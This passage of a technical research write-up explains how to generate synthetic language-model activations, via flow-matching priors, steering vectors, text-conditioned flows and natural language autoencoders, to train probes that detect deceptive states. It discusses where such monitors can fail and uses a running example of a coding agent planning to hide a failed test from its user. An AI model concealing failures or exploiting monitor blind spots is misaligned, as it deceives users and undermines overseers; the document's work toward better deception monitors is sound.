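At $t = 0$ the point is the activation, and at $t = 1$ it is pure noise. Differentiating with respect to $t$ gives the velocity at which the point moves along the line:

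$$\frac{dz_t}{dt} = \epsilon - z_0$$

During training, the network receives $z_t$ and $t$, but not $z_0$ or $\epsilon$, and has to predict this velocity. Its loss is the squared error of the prediction $\hat{u}$, averaged over many activations, noise vectors and values of $t$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{u}(z_t, t) - (\epsilon - z_0) \rVert^2$$

For example, if $z_0 = (1, -0.5)$, $\epsilon = (-0.6, 1.1)$ and $t = 0.25$, the network receives $(0.6, -0.1)$ and should output $(-1.6, 1.6)$.

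The network can't always predict the right velocity, because many combinations of activation and noise lead to the same point. The prediction with the lowest squared error is the average of all the velocities possible there, weighted by their probability. *Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* (Li, Bergner and colleagues, 2026) explains that if the network learned this average perfectly, following it from random starting points would produce exactly the distribution of the data. The resulting paths usually curve, even though every training line is straight.

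To generate an activation, the sampler starts from noise at $t = 1$ and repeatedly moves to a slightly lower value $t'$:

$$z_{t'} = z_t + \hat{u}(z_t, t)\,(t' - t)$$

A simple case shows what happens in one step. Suppose that an activation is a single number, which is +1 half the time and −1 the other half. Halfway through sampling, at $t = 0.5$, the sampler has reached 0.4. This point could lie on the line from +1 to a noise value of −0.2, or on the line from −1 to a noise value of 1.8. Noise as large as 1.8 is much rarer, so the first explanation has a probability of about 83%. The two velocities are $-0.2 - 1 = -1.2$ and $1.8 + 1 = 2.8$, and their weighted average is about −0.53. Moving from $t = 0.5$ to $t' = 0.45$ gives

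$$0.4 + (-0.53)(-0.05) \approx 0.426$$

At the new point, the probability of +1 has risen to 91% and the velocity is now about −0.88. The sampler therefore accelerates towards +1 and ends there.

The sampler takes many small steps because its early predictions are vague. At $t = 1$ the point contains no information about the activation, so the best guess is the mean. A one-step sampler would therefore turn every noise value into 0, which is not a possible activation in this example. Hinjos and Urcelay (2026), in *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, saw a similar effect when they trained GLPs on activations from models that process amino-acid sequences instead of text. Their samples collapsed into a small clump with a single step and spread out to match the real activations as they used more steps. Luo and colleagues needed about 20 steps for Llama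 before samples looked much like real activations on a two-dimensional plot.

### Repairing an activation

When a GLP starts from pure noise, it produces a random activation, and the builder has no control over what it represents. The builder can instead start from an existing activation, such as one with a steering vector added. The builder standardises this activation, mixes it with noise up to a chosen level $t_{\text{start}}$, and runs the sampler from there down to 0. The noise hides the details that make the activation unrealistic, and the network replaces them with details typical of real activations. Luo and colleagues adapted this step from SDEdit, an image-editing method.

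The starting noise level determines how much of the original activation remains. In the example with +1 and −1, suppose the builder adds noise to +1 and an ideal network removes it. With $t_{\text{start}} = 0.2$, the result is almost always +1 again. With 0.5 it flips to −1 about 16% of the time, and with 0.7 about 33% of the time. But a low noise level does little to correct an activation that was badly wrong at the start.

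Real activations have thousands of entries, and a property that affects many of them survives noise much better than a single number does. A faint or unusual property is more likely to be lost, because the network fills in what the noise has hidden with whatever was common in its training data. If deceptive intent leaves only a weak trace in the activation, denoising could remove it. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happens.

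Luo and colleagues used a starting level of 0.5 and 20 steps. In one experiment, they steered the chat version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama towards an "evil" persona. With the repair, they could raise the steering strength from 2 to 3 without further loss of fluency, and the persona was clearer. In a test on positive sentiment, the repair helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as a typical activation. These results show that the repair can preserve a strong, deliberate edit, but they don't show that it preserves subtle ones.

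Hinjos and Urcelay found that the repair can also introduce a bias of its own. They used a higher starting level, 0.7, to steer properties of proteins such as hydrophobicity (how strongly a protein repels water). For the most strongly steered activations, one repair lowered the GLP's loss, their measure of how unusual an activation is, from 1.743 to 0.944, compared with 0.869 for unedited activations. But when they ran the procedure without steering, the repair made proteins more hydrophobic on average, whether their initial hydrophobicity was low or high. Without the repair, both groups moved towards intermediate hydrophobicity.

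Repairing an activation by making it more typical moves it in a particular direction. If a builder repairs all the positives and none of the negatives, a probe can learn to recognise the repair instead of the unwanted state. Putting the negatives through the same repair would at least make that shortcut harder to learn.

The improvement also disappeared once Hinjos and Urcelay used the repaired activations to generate proteins. When they ran the model on the finished sequences, the activations were no more typical than those from sequences made without the repair. They attribute this to how the sequences were rewritten, rather than to the GLP. A repaired vector can therefore look realistic at one layer without leading to an output that produces a similar vector when run through the model.

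### Size, cost and scaling

The network inside a GLP is a stack of MLP blocks, each also receiving the current value of $t$. It has no attention layers because it handles one activation at a time. Luo and colleagues found early on that the network had to be wide compared with the activations, and settled on a width of twice their length. For the smaller Llama, they trained GLPs with 0.5, 0.9, 1.7 and 3.3 billion parameters. The largest has about three times as many parameters as the model whose activations it generates. The single GLP for the larger Llama has 3.4 billion.

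Every training run fit on one A100 GPU, and the longest took 5.6 days. An academic group could manage this, although both Llama models are tiny by 2026 standards. No one has reported how much compute a GLP for a frontier model would need. Its activation vectors would be longer and would take more compute to collect.

For the smaller Llama, the loss fell smoothly as training compute $C$ increased:

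$$L(C) = 0.52 + 435.1 \cdot C^{-0.169}$$

Here $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training activations. A network that always predicted a velocity of 0 would have a loss of about 2, because the noise and the standardised activation each contribute a variance of 1. The floor of 0.52 is the estimated loss with unlimited compute, since even a perfect network can't determine exactly which activation and noise produced a point.

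The part of the loss above the floor halves with each 60-fold increase in compute, because $60^{-0.169} \approx 0.5$. The largest GLP for the smaller Llama used about $2 \times 10^{19}$ operations, for which the formula gives a loss of 0.76, or 0.24 above the floor. Reducing that gap to 0.12 would take 60 times as much compute, or about eleven months on one GPU at the speed of the longest run.

Lower loss also went with better steering and with internal features that identified concepts better, so builders can use loss to track progress during training. The same formula may not hold for other models. Hinjos and Urcelay fitted the same kind of curve to their protein GLPs and got an exponent of 0.056 instead of 0.169, which means much slower improvement. Their runs covered only about a tenfold range of compute, which is too narrow to estimate the floor reliably.

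### Very large activations

A few entries in a transformer's activations can be thousands of times larger than the rest. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports that these massive activations appear at a few tokens and always in the same entries. One or two early blocks add them to the residual stream, and blocks near the end cancel them out. They are therefore present in the middle layers, where builders usually place monitors and where Luo and colleagues trained their GLPs.

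Massive activations distort both standardisation and the squared-error loss. If an entry lies between −1 and 1 in 999 activations and equals 1,000 in one more, the outlier raises the standard deviation to about 32. Standardisation then squeezes the ordinary values into a range about 0.06 wide but leaves the outlier at about 32. An error of that size adds about 1,000 to the squared loss, so the network learns mostly about the outlier.

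Li and colleagues ran into this problem with FlowSteer, a method that shortens a model's written reasoning. FlowSteer uses flow matching to turn activations from long-winded reasoning into activations like those from concise reasoning, so it starts from real activations instead of noise. To limit the effect of outliers, they centered each entry on its median and scaled it by its interquartile range (the width of the middle half of its values), instead of using the mean and standard deviation. They also replaced the squared error with the Huber loss, which grows quadratically for errors up to 1 and linearly beyond that.

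Both changes were necessary. Without steering, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model solved 66.6% of a set of mathematics problems. With FlowSteer trained in the standard way, it solved 0.4% and wrote meaningless text until it reached the length limit. Accuracy stayed below 2% with either change alone and rose to 78.6% with both.

Luo and colleagues used ordinary standardisation and squared error, and their GLPs trained without such collapse, probably because they left out the opening token. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that massive activations occur mainly on the first token and on other tokens with little meaning. Li and colleagues trained on activations at paragraph breaks, which may be among those tokens.

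The Huber loss may also be less suitable for a GLP than for FlowSteer. Li and colleagues justify it by noting that errors usually fall below 1 during training, where the Huber loss behaves like the squared error. But a GLP has to estimate an activation obscured by random noise, so its errors stay large. A loss of 0.76 corresponds to a typical error of 0.87, so many individual errors exceed 1. The network would then no longer learn the exact average velocity, which could somewhat distort its samples. It is probably better to find the tokens with massive activations first and exclude them from both the generator and the monitor than to rely on the Huber loss.

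### Choosing the layer, tokens and text

A GLP models only the kind of activations it was trained on, so the builder should train it on activations like those the monitor will read. The layer is usually the easiest choice. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* uses a middle layer, and the probes in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) read layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. A GLP for a monitor like these would need training at the same layer of the same model.

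The generator's training activations should also come from the token positions the monitor reads. Luo and colleagues drew on nearly every token in their documents, so a random sample from the GLP could represent a comma in a recipe or a claim in an argument. If a monitor reads only the assistant's replies, its builder should train the generator on tokens from replies.

Web text contains few conversations in a chat model's own format and few of the tool calls and results that fill an agent's transcript, so it is a poor match for the text that most monitors are used on. Luo and colleagues found that a GLP trained on the base version of Llama works reasonably well on the chat version. When they replaced real activations with versions that the GLP had noised and restored, the model's next-token prediction loss rose by 0.051 for the base version and 0.086 for the chat version. However, they ran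 both tests on web text, so the results are weak evidence of how well the GLP would handle a chat or an agent's work. A builder should include large numbers of chat and agent transcripts in the training data, ideally ones that the monitored model wrote.

The generator's training data should exclude the transcripts used to test the monitor. Otherwise the generator may reproduce features of the test set, and the monitor will look better than it is. Hinjos and Urcelay had the same problem. About 98% of their evaluation proteins were also in the pool they drew training data from, so they removed all of these proteins from the pool before training.

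### Sampling one token at a time

Most monitors combine information from many tokens, but a GLP samples each token's activation separately, so a set of samples won't form a realistic response even if each one is realistic. Suppose one response in ten is deceptive, every response has 100 tokens, and a probe scores each token 1 in deceptive responses and 0 in honest ones. Deceptive responses then average 1 and honest responses average 0. If a builder assembles artificial responses from 100 independently sampled tokens each, nearly all of them will average close to 0.1 and none will average 1, even though the overall proportion of deceptive tokens is correct.

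How much this matters depends on how the monitor combines its scores. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) includes probes that read only the last token of a passage, and single samples could be enough for those. The windowed Gemini probe averages over ten neighbouring tokens. In the example above, independent sampling would produce a window of ten deceptive tokens only once in ten billion attempts. Independent samples are even less suited to *ActMap* (2026), which estimates how uncertain a model is about its answer. It reads every layer at every token of the answer and uses measures such as the average change from one token to the next, which are meaningless for unrelated samples.

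A linear probe that averages its scores over a response is an exception. The average score before the sigmoid equals the score of the average activation, so the generator needs to produce only one vector per response. *Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) comes close to providing such a generator. Its models take a language model's activations on a prompt and predict the distribution of the average activation over the answer, before the answer is generated. They are meant for forecasting, but a builder could in principle sample from the same distribution to train a probe.

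Steering experiments provide some evidence that links between tokens matter. In *Beyond Steering Vector*, Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a flow that changes the activations of a whole passage to express a given concept. When they removed the part that shares information between tokens, the steering score fell from 1.015 to 0.969 on a scale from 0 to 2. The drop is small, and steering text is a different task from detecting deception. For monitors, the arithmetic above is a stronger reason for concern.

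Luo and colleagues also trained one GLP on all 16 layers of the smaller Llama by giving it the layer number as an extra input. The activations it generated for the middle layer were slightly less realistic than those from a GLP trained only on that layer. It also samples each layer separately, so a monitor that combines several layers would receive vectors that never occurred together. Editing the activations from a real transcript and then repairing them with the GLP would probably preserve more of the links between tokens and layers, but the GLP would still repair each activation independently of the others.

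The GLP's only inputs are a noisy vector and $t$, plus the layer number in the multi-layer version, so a builder can't request deceptive states. Waiting for them to turn up by chance wouldn't work either. If one training activation in 10,000 came from a deceptive passage, a perfect generator would produce about one such state per 10,000 samples, and finding it would require a monitor that already worked. To request a particular state, the builder needs a generator that also takes a description as input. *UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains one by adding text, the layer and the token position to the inputs of a flow-matching network.

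## Generating a state from a written description

A builder who wants to monitor a coding agent may need activations that fit the description "the assistant plans to hide a failed test from the user". There are four main ways to produce them. The simplest is to add a steering vector to a natural activation. A text-conditioned flow such as UniSteer can edit the activation instead. An activation reconstructor computes a vector from text alone, and a variant of this method runs the reconstructor on two texts and adds the difference between the two vectors to a natural activation. Researchers developed these methods to steer models or explain their activations, so most of the evidence concerns what a model writes after an edit, and there is little on how a monitor would respond to the edited activations.

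### Adding a steering vector

To compute a steering vector, the builder needs text that evokes the described state and text that doesn't. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses one of the least compute-intensive methods. The prompt is "Tell me about" followed by a concept word, and the steering vector is the activation at the prompt's last token minus the average activation for 100 unrelated nouns. Once that average is available, each new concept requires only one run of the model on a short prompt. But a vector computed from "Tell me about hiding a failed test" would probably represent the topic of hiding failed tests rather than a plan to hide one.

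Contrasting prompts can be more specific. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes two standard methods. Activation Addition subtracts the activation on one prompt from the activation on another, and Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) averages this difference over many pairs:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^+ - h_i^-\right)$$

Here $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ are the activations on the two prompts in pair $i$. As before, the builder adds a multiple of this vector, $\alpha v$, to a natural activation $h$.

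*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) describes a procedure called persona vectors, in which a language model turns a written definition into contrasting pairs of prompts. The builder combines each pair with a set of questions. With five pairs and 100 questions, the builder runs the monitored model 1,000 times to get 500 activation differences. The builder can read the activation at the end of the prompt or average it over the response. For a plan to deceive, the end-of-prompt activation may mostly capture the instruction to deceive, while the response average also captures the wording of the lie.

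The same activations can also produce different steering vectors, so a description doesn't determine a single one. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) lists several alternatives to averaging the differences, such as averaging only the positives or taking the axis along which the differences vary most.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used steering vectors for a model's belief that it is being tested, which it can hold without mentioning it. They subtracted the activations on a control prompt from those on a prompt stating that the model was being tested, then added the result at every layer while Claude Opus 4.6 worked on six evaluations. To measure the effect, they turned activations into text with an activation verbalizer and counted the transcripts in which this text indicated that the model suspected a test. The count rose on all six evaluations, including some where the model never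 wrote about being tested.

A short written statement can produce a vector that shifts a model's unspoken state in the intended direction. But the prompt used to make that vector states a fact outright, and a model that infers the same fact from clues may represent it differently.

Adding the same steering vector to 1,000 honest activations also creates no variety, because the new activations differ from one another exactly as the originals did. The new activations lack any variety specific to deception, such as the difference between a nervous cover-up and a routine omission.

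Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025), in *HyperSteer*, trained a network that computes a steering vector directly from a description. They used about 16,000 descriptions and a single A100 GPU. A language model rated how well the steered responses expressed the concept, how well they followed the user's instruction and how fluent they were, and these ratings were combined into a score from 0 to 2. On descriptions that were not in the training data, HyperSteer scored 0.608 with the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 and 0.934 with the 9-billion-parameter version. Putting the description in the prompt instead scored higher, at 0.762 and 1.091.

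These HyperSteer scores come from a version that also takes the model's activations on the current prompt as input, so its vector changes with the context. A version given only the description scored 0.373 and 0.633. The best change to an activation therefore seems to depend on the activation itself, which is a reason to try a flow.

### Editing with a text-conditioned flow

To train UniSteer, Shi and colleagues collected about 270,000 labelled examples from existing datasets on personality traits, helpfulness, harmlessness, specific concepts and formatting rules. They ran the target model on each text and recorded activations at selected layers and tokens of the response. They turned each label into a short condition, usually "Be [trait]", such as "Be evil". If an example had several labels, they combined the labels into one condition. A small text-embedding model encodes the condition before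 it reaches the flow network.

UniSteer edits an activation by carrying it part of the way to noise under a condition that describes it as it is, and then back under the condition the builder wants. Let $F_c^{s \to t}$ stand for following the flow from time $s$ to time $t$ under condition $c$, with 0 for a clean activation and 1 for pure noise, as in the previous section. (Shi and colleagues number time the other way round.) The edit is

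$$h' = F_{c_2}^{\lambda \to 0}\left(F_{c_1}^{0 \to \lambda}(h)\right)$$

where $c_1$ is the source condition, $c_2$ is the target condition and $\lambda$ sets how far the activation goes towards noise. Unlike the GLP's repair, this procedure adds no random noise. The same activation and conditions always give the same result.

As a one-dimensional example, suppose honest activations are normally distributed around 0 and deceptive ones around 2, both with a variance of 1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, an ideal network takes an honest activation of 0.5 to about 0.35 and then back to 1.09. With $\lambda = 1$, the activation ends at 2.5, which is as far above the deceptive average as it was above the honest one. A full inversion therefore changes the property while preserving the activation's other features, but an inversion to 0.5 moves it only 29% of the way. The edit is the same as adding a steering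 vector here because the two groups differ only in their average. A flow can do more than a steering vector if the groups also differ in other ways, such as their spread.

Shi and colleagues used a $\lambda$ of 0.5 or 0.6 in most experiments and strengthened the edit with classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation. During training, they sometimes left the condition blank, so the network also learned a velocity $u_\varnothing$ that doesn't depend on any description. In its usual form, guidance then exaggerates the difference that the condition makes:

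$$u = u_\varnothing + w\,(u_c - u_\varnothing)$$

With $w = 1$, the sampler follows the flow that the network learned for the condition. Shi and colleagues searched values of $w$ from 5 to 30 for most tasks and from 50 to 70 for specific concepts. Such high values are reasonable for steering, but the resulting activations no longer follow the distribution that the network learned for the condition. If they are used as positive examples for a monitor, they might exaggerate the condition's features.

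UniSteer steered well on most tasks. For three personality traits (evil, sycophantic and hallucinating), it raised the average trait score of Qwen2.5-7B from 5 to 82 out of 100. CAA did almost as well, reaching 81, but on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 it reached only 28, compared with 78 for UniSteer. These averages exclude responses that a judge found too incoherent. For specific concepts, UniSteer scored 0.68 out of 2 on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.60 for LoReFT, which learns a separate edit for each concept, and 0.11 for CAA. UniSteer did less well with formatting rules. The share of responses that met all the automatically checked rules rose from 10.4% to 13.1% on the harder set and stayed at 21.5% on the easier one.

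The edits also depended on the token's position. When the condition required the response to start with certain words, edits at the first tokens pointed much more clearly in the direction associated with that condition than later edits did. This could be useful for representing a plan that a model forms at one point in a transcript and carries out at another.

These results are weak evidence about new descriptions, because Shi and colleagues designed the training data to cover every type of attribute they tested. Their list of behaviours includes truthfulness and sycophancy, but not concealment. "The assistant plans to hide a failed test from the user" also differs in form from "Be evil", because it describes a situation rather than giving an instruction.

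The flow that Jin and colleagues trained provides better evidence on new descriptions. On unseen concepts with the smaller Gemma 2 model, it scored 1.015, well above both HyperSteer and prompting. It needed many training concepts to do this, overtaking prompting somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500. Adding a steering vector is a special case of this flow, in which the velocity is the same everywhere. When Jin and colleagues took one step instead of three, the score fell to 0.837, so it helps to change direction along the way.

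But the flow's training only rewards making the model write the desired text and penalizes treating different concepts alike. Nothing in this training keeps the edited activation close to activations the model would compute itself. UniSteer's training suits a monitor better in this respect, because its targets are natural activations.

UniSteer can also classify activations. Shi and colleagues took activations from models processing ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic and harmless statements. They moved each activation partway to noise and back, once under a toxic label and once under a non-toxic label, and chose the label under which it ended closer to its starting point. On Qwen2.5-7B, this gave an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.86 for the best of three other methods. With exact calculation, the activation would return to its starting point under either label, because the path back would retrace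 the path out. The classification must therefore depend on errors from using a limited number of steps, which are apparently smaller when the label fits.

The ToxiGen result suggests that the network has learned how activations on toxic text differ from those on harmless text, but doesn't show that it can generate realistic examples of either. A trained UniSteer could in principle generate new activations for a condition from pure noise, but all the experiments edit existing ones. Training took ten passes through the data on two GPUs, and each target model needs its own flow. The largest target had 7 billion parameters.

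### Reconstructing a state from text alone

An activation reconstructor is one half of a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced. The other half is the verbalizer, a copy of the target model prompted to explain an activation. The activation replaces one token's input vector, and the verbalizer writes four or five short passages about it. The reconstructor is another copy of the model, cut off after the layer that the activation came from. It reads the explanation, and a learned affine map turns its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

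An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because the model has never received a middle-layer activation as an input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and described what a language model would be keeping track of at the end of each one. They trained the verbalizer to produce these descriptions from the corresponding activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse.

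They then trained both halves together. The verbalizer wrote explanations and received a higher reward the closer the reconstruction came to the original, while the reconstructor learned from the same explanations by ordinary regression. They measured the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(d) \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

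Here $d$ is the explanation, $R(d)$ is the reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. FVE is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the average. It was typically 0.3–0.4 after the warm start and reached 0.6–0.8 after joint training on Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

An FVE of 0.7 means that the squared error is 30% of the natural variance. The error is unlikely to look like random noise. Like a one-step sampler, the reconstructor predicts an average, here the average of all activations that fit a description, which may not resemble any natural state. Reconstructions would also vary less than natural activations. With an ideal reconstructor and an FVE of 0.7, they would have only 70% of the natural variance.

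The reconstructor always produces the same vector for the same description, so for variety the builder has to vary the descriptions or add noise. The reconstruction error $h - R(d)$, measured on natural activations, might be a source of realistic noise, although nobody seems to have tested this. Training also scales all activations to a length of 1, so the builder has to restore a natural length before giving the state to a monitor.

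The form of the description probably matters too. The reconstructor was trained on NLA explanations, which describe the type of text, its context and the words likely to come next. A single sentence about the assistant's intentions looks quite different. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that future reconstructors could learn to produce steering vectors and probes from descriptions, which would be closer to what a builder needs.

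Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained an NLA on Qwen3-8B that can handle averages over up to 256 neighbouring tokens, which makes it more suitable for monitors that average over many tokens. Its reconstructor could supply one average activation for a whole passage, which is all a linear probe needs if it averages its scores. However, the NLA scales each activation to the same length before averaging, so the probe would have to do the same.

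Bazzani and Mossing also found that better reconstruction doesn't always make explanations more useful. One of their tests checked whether an explanation mentioned a plausible method for a math problem that the model had answered without writing out its steps. Scores on this test rose during the first 100 training steps and then fell, even though reconstruction kept improving. FVE alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a reconstructor has learned about hidden reasoning.

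Training an NLA takes far more compute than computing a steering vector. For Gemma-3-27B, joint training took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. But a builder who monitors a popular open model may not need to train one, because Neuronpedia (2026), an online platform for interpretability tools, offers trained NLAs and links to the training code. Once an NLA exists, generating a state takes less compute than one run of the target model on a short text.

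### Adding the difference between two reconstructions

Instead of using a reconstruction as the state, the builder can edit a natural activation's explanation and use the reconstructor to work out the corresponding change:

$$\Delta = R(d_{\text{edit}}) - R(d_{\text{orig}}), \qquad h' = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the added vector is half as long as the original activation. The advantage is easiest to see if the builder adds $\Delta$ without rescaling it and measures everything on the same scale:

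$$h + \Delta = R(d_{\text{edit}}) + \left(h - R(d_{\text{orig}})\right)$$

The result is the edited reconstruction plus the difference between the original state and its reconstruction. This cancels errors common to both reconstructions and preserves details that the explanation left out.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on a rhyming couplet. The first line ends with "grab it", and Claude Opus 4.6 normally ends the second with "rabbit". At the line break between them, the verbalizer's explanation already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the explanation, and added the resulting difference at the line break. At strengths of 0.5 and above, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the edit worked only about half the time, and some completions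 were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

They also replaced the activation with the edited reconstruction, scaled to the original length. The swap didn't change what Opus 4.6 wrote, but on Haiku 3.5 it consistently produced "mouse" when the NLA was trained at the layer where earlier research had located the rhyme plan. So a reconstruction can replace a natural state in at least one case, but success may depend heavily on the layer. A builder whose monitor reads a different layer can't assume the same description will work there.

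A second edit targeted something closer to a belief. The system prompt showed that even numbers earned a reward, the user asked for an odd number, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and averaged the differences over five explanations of the same token. Adding this vector made odd answers much more common and was more effective than adding a random vector. They interpret this as evidence that the explanation captured the model's belief about the reward. However, the behaviour was sensitive to small details of the prompt.

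Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, offer a weaker interpretation. The difference vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as if the prompt had said that even numbers were penalised. This would still show that the state affects the answer, but the state could represent the instructions instead of a belief. The distinction matters for a deception monitor because a vector for "the assistant plans to hide a failed test" may put the model in the same state as a prompt containing that sentence, and developers can already train monitors on such prompts without an NLA.

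### Reasoning traces

Agents write long chains of reasoning, which are harder for a reconstructor than ordinary text. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) trained an NLA on Qwen3-1.7B with web and chat text. Its FVE was 0.63 on new text of the same kinds but only 0.30 on reasoning traces. It therefore left 70% of the variance unexplained on those traces, more than twice the share left by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' better NLAs.

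An agent monitor may have to read these same activations, when the model is working out what to tell the user. If a builder generates positives with a reconstructor this inaccurate and collects negatives from real traces, the two sets will differ in many ways unrelated to deception. The figure of 0.30 comes from one small model and 456 token positions, and an NLA trained on agent transcripts might do much better, which is why Vitenko recommends training on reasoning. Until someone tries it, builders should measure FVE on their own agent's transcripts instead of relying on a figure for web text.

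The difference between two reconstructions was useful even on this kind of text. Vitenko wanted to shorten reasoning by discouraging the model from repeatedly checking its work. One solution to a mathematics problem had 35 places where the next paragraph began with a word such as "Wait" or "But". At each place, Vitenko replaced the last part of the explanation, which predicts the next words, with a prediction that the solution would continue. Vitenko then scaled the 35 differences to the same length and averaged them into a single direction.

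Adding this direction at paragraph breaks shortened the model's answers to the GSM8K set of school mathematics problems by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. Random directions of the same length didn't shorten answers in a similar test. The direction also worked on Qwen models with up to 235 billion parameters, after Vitenko fitted a linear map from the small model's activations to the larger model's. With such a map, a builder could avoid training a large NLA. But when Vitenko used these maps to reconstruct the activations of two larger models, FVE was only 0.33 and 0.39, so the maps are better suited to differences between states than to complete states.

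VERS also shows that the starting activation matters. At ordinary paragraph breaks, a single edit predicting doubt raised the share of next paragraphs that began with doubt from 8.8% to 35.1%. When Vitenko averaged the same kind of edit over the 35 places where doubt was already about to occur, the resulting direction didn't increase doubt. Those activations probably already contained most of what the edit was meant to add. A builder who wants deceptive states should therefore edit honest activations rather than those from passages that already contain some deception.

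The wording of the edit also matters. Directions built from different solutions or different places had cosine similarities of 0.93 to 0.999, where 1 means they point the same way. Five paraphrases of the replacement text gave directions with an average similarity of only 0.754, or an angle of about 41 degrees. This is compatible with the finding by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues that paraphrasing an explanation barely lowers FVE, because the difference between two similar reconstructions is a short vector, and small changes in either one can change its direction a lot. A builder should try several wordings, both to add variety and to see how much the result depends on an arbitrary choice.

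An edit can also miss distinctions in natural activations. Vitenko separated doubts that corrected a wrong answer from redundant ones, and a probe could partly tell them apart, with an AUROC of 0.75. But directions built from the two groups were almost identical, with a similarity of 0.98–0.99, probably because both used the same replacement text. If so, an edit that only mentions hiding a failure won't recover the difference between a deliberate cover-up and a careless omission, even if the model represents it.

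### One description, four candidate states

For the failed test, the four methods would need different materials. In the table, $s$ is a natural activation length.

| Method | Inputs | Candidate state | Source of variety | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | Natural activation, contrasting prompts | $h + \alpha v$ | Natural activations | From one short run to about 1,000 responses |
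| Text-conditioned flow | Natural activation, two conditions | $F_{c_2}^{\lambda \to 0}(F_{c_1}^{0 \to \lambda}(h))$ | Natural activations; possibly random noise | Labelled data and a flow for each target model |
| Reconstructor | Description | $s\,R(d)$ | Descriptions, added noise | Training an NLA, unless one is available |
| Difference of reconstructions | Natural activation, original and edited explanations | $h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \Delta / \lVert \Delta \rVert$ | Natural activations, edits | Same NLA, plus an explanation for each activation |

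To make a steering vector, the builder could ask a language model for pairs of system prompts, one instructing the agent to leave failed tests out of its report and the other instructing it to include them. The builder would run the monitored model with each prompt on 100 coding tasks that each contain a failed test, average the differences in activations between paired prompts, and add the result to activations from honest reports. This method doesn't determine how strongly to apply the vector or what it represents. Because the agent is following an instruction, the vector may represent obedience to a strange request as much as a plan to mislead the user.

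With UniSteer, the builder would start from an honest report on a failed test. The source condition could be "Be honest about test results", and the target condition could be the description itself. UniSteer's training includes no conditions like this one, so the flow might produce a more familiar state instead, such as general dishonesty. The description also leaves out which test failed and whether the agent has already decided what to write, so those details have to come from the starting activation. If the builder starts from a transcript in which every test passed, the result combines a plan to hide a failure with a context that contains no failure.

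The builder should give the reconstructor a description closer to an NLA explanation. For example, the builder might write that a coding agent has just seen one test fail, intends to leave this out of its summary, and will probably write next that the work is complete. This description doesn't specify the programming language, the transcript length or the exact token, so the reconstructor will fill them in with something close to an average. The builder could write hundreds of versions with different details, but each generated state would still lack whatever the reconstructor can't recover from text.

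To use a difference, the builder would choose a real transcript in which the agent saw a failed test and then reported it. Suppose the explanation just before the report predicts a sentence about the failure. Changing only this prediction to "all tests pass" isn't enough, because an agent that had misread the test results would write the same sentence sincerely. The builder also has to add that the agent knows about the failure and wants the user to believe otherwise. If the original explanation doesn't mention the failure, the builder has to add that too, and the difference will then contain the failed test as well as the plan to hide it.

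For an agent monitor, the difference is probably the best of the four methods to try first if an NLA is available. It keeps the context of a real transcript and can express a specific change, and VERS suggests it can work even where full reconstruction is poor. A steering vector takes much less compute and makes a good baseline. Any of these methods, though, could produce a state that represents a model reading about an assistant's plan rather than one that has the plan.

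## Testing whether a generated state is realistic

A generated state can be useless if it is unlike anything the monitored model computes. A probe trained on such states may learn to recognise generated states rather than what they are meant to represent, and a monitor that misses one may have missed something that never occurs. A state is more realistic if it statistically resembles natural states, if the model processes it as it processes natural ones, and if some input produces it. A state can have one of these properties without the others. For example, GPT-2 responds differently to natural states and to random states with the same mean and covariance.

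### The Fréchet distance

The usual statistical comparison comes from image generation. The builder fits a multivariate normal distribution (a Gaussian) to the natural states and another to the generated ones, then calculates the Fréchet distance between them. *A Study on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (2022) gives the formula:

$$\text{FD} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

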